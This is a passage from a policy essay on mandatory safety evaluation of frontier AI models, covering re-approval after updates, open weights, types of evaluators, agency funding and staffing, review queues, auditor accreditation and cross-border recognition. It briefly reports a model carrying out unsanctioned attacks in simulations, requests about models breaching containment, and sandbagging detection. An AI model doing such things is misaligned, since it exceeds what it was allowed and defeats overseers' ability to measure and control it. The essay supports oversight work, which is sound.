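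Access to a model's reasoning is useful only while people can understand it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* recommends that policymakers ensure models' reasoning stays readable. That would restrict how developers train models, so legislators would need more than a rule about access.

### Updates after approval

Levy and Perl would require a new certificate, based on the same test and limit as before, whenever a developer materially updates a system or its field of use changes. The principle is sound, but developers change models so often that a full evaluation each time would be impractical. A law could instead require a short comparison test after every update, and a full evaluation if the results change by more than a set amount.

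The evaluation has to compare a new model with its predecessor on individual tasks as well as on average. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set of tasks. A new version could therefore score better overall while refusing fewer dangerous requests.

A developer can change what a model does without altering the model itself, by giving it a new tool, loosening a filter or letting it work ten times longer on each task. AISI's results suggest that the extra working time alone can take a model from completing two-hour hacking tasks to completing day-long ones. Changes to tools, permissions, safeguards and token budgets should therefore reopen an approval. Approvals should also expire, because computing gets cheaper, and criminals may be able to afford in two years a budget that only a government can afford now.

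### Internal use and open weights

For models that stay inside the company, a law could require containment and incident reporting once training passes a compute threshold. It could also require an evaluation before such a model writes code or runs experiments on the company's ordinary systems. Enforcing this would mean inspecting companies, since outsiders can't see a model that isn't sold.

A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up control of the model for good. Anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards and train the model further, so a test of the finished product would be largely irrelevant. Before publication, the evaluator would have to test the model without safeguards, and again after a skilled team had trained it for the dangerous task.

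AISI estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. If a closed model fails a test because of that ability, the public may be able to download a similar model in only about half a year, possibly from a developer in a country without such a test. A rule that covers only closed models would then provide little more than time to prepare.

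Evaluators of open weights also have to judge what people will get out of a model years later, with better methods and cheaper computing. AISI is working on ways to predict the results of high-budget runs from lower-budget ones. Until these predictions are reliable, evaluators have to require a wider safety margin to pass open weights than to pass a model that its developer can still switch off.

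## Who would carry out the evaluations, at what cost and speed

Compulsory tests would need hacking experts, biologists, a lot of computing power and access that developers guard closely. A law could give the work to a government institute, to accredited private bodies that developers pay, to an industry-funded body under public oversight, or to evaluators who work inside the developer's company. Today's evaluators depend heavily on developers' goodwill, and none appears able to test every frontier model before release.

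### Four kinds of evaluator

| | Government institute | Accredited private body | Industry-funded body | Evaluators inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Taxpayers | The developer | All developers, through a levy | The developer or the government |
| Who appoints | Ministers or officials | Usually the developer, from an approved list | A board that a regulator supervises | A regulator, or the developer if the law allows it |
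| Access and clearances | Classified information; access to models only if the law or the developer grants it | What the contract or the law provides; few cleared staff | Access as a condition of membership; clearances through government partners | Close to an employee's access; clearances only if the government grants them |
| Who is liable for a wrong pass | Often nobody | The body, to its client; to victims only under some national laws | Possibly nobody | Mainly the developer |
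| Main route to capture | Political pressure | Fear of losing the client | Industry influence over budget and board | Daily contact and hopes of a job |

A government institute's main advantage is access to classified information. A tester who knows which steps delayed past weapons programmes can check whether a model helps with those steps. But victims of a bad decision by the institute may be unable to sue it. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court held that victims could not sue the FAA for negligently certifying a Boeing 707 on which a fire later killed most of those aboard. The Court treated how thoroughly to check manufacturers as a policy choice that the law leaves to officials.

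A private body that depends on the developer's fees has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence on how to reduce that incentive comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues describe a two-year experiment there in which they assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

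The method should partly carry over to AI. Random assignment and pooled fees would stop developers from dropping critical evaluators, though random assignment needs a reasonable number of qualified evaluators to choose from. Repeat measurements would help less until tests have agreed pass marks, because two teams could honestly reach different conclusions.

An industry-funded body, such as FINRA or the standards body that Hassabis proposes, does not depend on any single developer's money and could pay salaries closer to the industry's. The industry as a whole could still press it for easier tests. American courts have generally given FINRA immunity from damages for its regulatory work, so a similar body for AI might be as hard to sue as a government agency.

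Evaluators inside the company can watch training and internal use. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly stations inspectors at power plants, and moves them on after at most seven years so that they don't become too close to the staff. Those inspectors work for the commission and the plant can't remove them, whereas METR's investigators worked at OpenAI on terms the company had agreed to.

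One sensible way to combine these approaches would be for a government institute to run the classified tests and private evaluators to run the rest. A regulator would assign the private evaluators and pay them from a common fund.

### The American centre

Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) describes a struggling federal centre. CAISI, renamed CAISSI (the last two letters stand for "Super Intelligence"), gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has stopped publishing its research.

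The centre has also lost two directors this year. The government dismissed the first within days of hiring him in April. The second, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of the centre's parent institute is now also its acting director.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently become involved and that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the administration will alter or mute findings the industry dislikes. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, and if the centre publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether anyone has altered its findings.

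Congress could make the centre more secure by writing it into law and authorising its funding. In June a House committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte that would do both, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money. This support is useful but slightly awkward, because the centre tests OpenAI's models.

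### The British institute

Britain's AISI has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing capacity worth over £1.5 billion. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says the government announced another £120 million for it in October. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, calls it the world's best-funded agency for testing frontier models.

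But AISI sees models before release only because developers let it, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them. The UK government also has other ties to these companies. The Treasury's announcement includes a new biosecurity laboratory, separate from AISI, that will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic.

So far these ties do not seem to have stopped the institute from publishing unfavorable findings. In September, AISI reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than the company's earlier models did.

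### The EU's unit and its panel

The EU has the strongest legal powers but a small staff to use them. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit for the most capable models at 36 people, slightly below the Commission's figure of over 40. The Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies, but this may be the same team, since the number is so close to the unit's existing size.

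Estimates of what the Office needs are much higher. The researcher Théophile Touzet thinks supervising the most capable models will probably require more than 150 people, according to Dagens PS' *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish report that attributes slow hiring to rigid pay scales. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* quotes Axel Voss, a German member of Parliament, calling for at least 200 in the safety and compliance units alone. It also found that at least two of the Office's staff had left for AISI within a year. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian report that draws on Politico.

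In June, the Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts for two-year terms, which adds knowledge that the Office lacks. Members may not work for a model provider or have a contract with one, and their declarations of interest are public, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. Most are academics, which makes them more independent than most private evaluators, but they have other jobs and can't replace full-time testers.

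The panel first met in person on 23 November. By then it had contributed questions to the European Commission's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, including one about every case in which a model had breached containment, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

### What an evaluation takes

A limited test can be quick. The Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published their first results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 was clearly behind the best American models, but it completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

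The institutes completed the evaluation in a week by testing only for hacking, with a selection of their usual tests. K3's overall score came from one benchmark of 41 tasks, so its margin of error was wider than for other models. A week was long enough to produce a useful warning about one risk, but not enough evidence to certify the model.

Public figures on cost are scarce, so these estimates are rough. Ten attempts at the simulated attack, at up to 100 million tokens each, would use at most a billion tokens and cost no more than $5,000 at an assumed price of $5 per million tokens. If a strict rule required 30,000 runs of 30 million tokens each, they would cost $4.5 million at the same price.

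Staff costs are harder to estimate. In about two years of testing, AISI evaluated more than 30 models, or roughly 15 a year. If it spent its whole £66 million budget on 15 models, each evaluation would cost £4.4 million. AISI also does research and awards grants, so its tests have probably cost much less.

Divided among sixty evaluations a year, the British budget would provide £1.1 million for each and the American budget about $167,000. Companies that spend billions a year on AI could afford even several million per model. Qualified staff are scarcer than money, and a shortage of them would delay evaluations.

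### A queue of models

If ten developers each release six models a year and each review takes 30 days, an average of about five reviews will be running at any time (60 reviews per year × 30/365 of a year).

Five teams would not be enough, however. They could complete 61 reviews a year, which leaves almost no slack, and developers don't submit models at regular intervals. If submissions arrive at random, a queue forms whenever several come close together, and five teams would rarely clear it. The long-run average wait before a review started would be about seven months. A sixth team would cut the wait to about eight days.

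The table changes one assumption at a time. It assumes that submissions arrive at random, that a team reviews one model at a time and that all reviews take equally long. The waiting times are approximate.

| Assumption | Reviews running on average, with enough teams | Result with six teams | Teams needed for an average wait under ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 models a year, 30 days each | 4.9 | Average wait of 8 days | 6 |
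| Reviews take 40 days | 6.6 | Backlog grows by about 5 models a year | 8 |
| Reviews take 60 days | 9.9 | Backlog grows by about 24 models a year | 12 |
| Developers submit 12 models a year each | 9.9 | Backlog grows by about 47 models a year | 11 |
| A quick screening clears half the models | 2.5 | Average wait under a day | 4 |

When teams are almost fully occupied, adding ten days to each review or losing two teams would turn a short wait into a backlog that never stops growing. If each team has ten specialists, six teams need 60 people, more than the EU's whole safety unit has. A few resignations could delay every developer in the queue.

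Developers also watch each other's releases, so submissions may cluster more than the calculation assumes. If all ten submitted a model on the same day and all six teams were free, six models would be finished after 30 days and the other four after 60. Those four would only just meet the 60-day deadline in Gottheimer's bill, assuming it is counted from submission.

Screening is the cheapest way to shorten the queue. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that France's evaluation institute similarly advises evaluators with few resources to work out which results would change a decision, then start with light tests and go deeper only if those tests find something.

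If several countries each required their own tests, the work would multiply. Three 30-day reviews could run at the same time, but each country would then need its own teams. If a developer had to complete the reviews one after another, they would take 90 days, even with no wait for any of them to start.

### Accrediting the auditors

Private evaluators could add capacity, provided somebody checks that they are competent. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found 136 provisions on evaluation across 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier developer of their own. Only six of the provisions were in binding law. Of the 136, 90 involved self-assessment and 30 allowed assessment by an independent third party, with some overlap.

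The most explicit system for third-party certification was in Dubai's international financial centre, where the data protection commissioner accredits certification bodies. Bills in Kenya and Nigeria would have a regulator accredit AI auditors. But most of the 136 provisions specify a kind of test and not what counts as a pass, so an accredited auditor might have no definite standard to certify against. Schwab and colleagues also found that almost none of the public evaluation bodies in their sample had the power to act on their findings.

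ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, is an international standard for accrediting bodies that certify companies' AI management systems. Accreditation is meant to show that an auditor can check procedures and records, not that the auditor can elicit a model's hacking abilities in tests.

Accreditors could test evaluators by giving them a model with a hidden dangerous skill and seeing who finds it. Chemical laboratories already take similar tests. They regularly receive samples whose contents the organiser knows, and they risk losing their accreditation if they keep getting the answer wrong. AISI has used an auditing game to compare ten methods of detecting sandbagging, which could be a starting point.

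A certificate should also state how thorough the audit was. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. These levels rank the audit, unlike the EU's cybersecurity levels, which rank a product by the attackers it can resist. METR's six days at OpenAI would presumably fall near the bottom, given the limits OpenAI set.

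A low level is still useful and may be all a regulator needs for a modest update. The level mainly stops a company from presenting a short visit as a full inspection.

### Should a result count abroad?

A country that accepted another's evaluation would save time and need fewer specialists. The case for doing so is strongest for tests of what a model can do, because abilities such as writing an exploit do not vary by country. Safeguards may work less well in another language, so they need some local testing. How much risk to accept is a political decision, so governments could share test results while each sets its own pass mark.

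Countries can share test results only if they trust each other's testers, and secrecy makes that trust harder to establish. The NSA could tell the EU that a model had passed a classified test but might refuse to show the questions. The EU would then have to accept the result without checking it or repeat the work, but American export controls might prevent it from getting the model. Canada's safety institute recommends that evaluators publish their aims and methods but withhold dangerous details.

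Aviation regulators have accepted each other's safety certifications for decades, but the Boeing 737 MAX showed the limits of this practice. In March 2019 China grounded the plane two days before the American regulator did, and European regulators later carried out their own review before they let the plane fly again. Countries therefore need to keep some testing capacity of their own even if they normally accept foreign results.

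### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed that governments set up an international AI organisation to certify jurisdictions rather than companies. The organisation would check whether a country's rules and supervision met agreed standards, and the country would then license or inspect its own developers.

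Member states would enforce certification through trade. They could refuse goods made with AI from uncertified jurisdictions and refuse to sell those jurisdictions specialised chips or other inputs. This approach comes partly from the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits how well countries supervise their airlines. Countries have a strong reason to pass these audits, because other countries may restrict their flights if they fail.

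If an international body certified countries instead of individual models, most company secrets would stay inside the country that supervises the company, and the body could remain fairly small. But nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese. Refusing to certify the United States would mean asking member countries to give up the best models and most of the best chips, which few governments could do without. Certifying a country also proves little about any one model, because even a good regulator can miss a model's faults.

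Since 2023, governments have made more progress on joint testing than on binding commitments. The British and American AI safety institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together, and by the end of the year had tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. In November 2024, institutes from nine countries and the EU formed a network, which does not include China.

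The network has since moved towards measurement. In December 2025 it replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in its name with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science", and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Two months later the American centre wrote that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions (CAISI, 2026). In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance on best practice, which is meant to make different evaluators' results comparable. Governments would need such a common method to recognise one another's results, but the guidance does not oblige them to do so.

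In September, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen committed the EU to work with Canada, Britain and others on evaluating and verifying models, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that Finland and Norway are leading an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety. Twenty other countries have signed the initiative, and the EU supports it. The US government opposes international regulation of AI, so such a body might have to start without the US, where most frontier models are developed.
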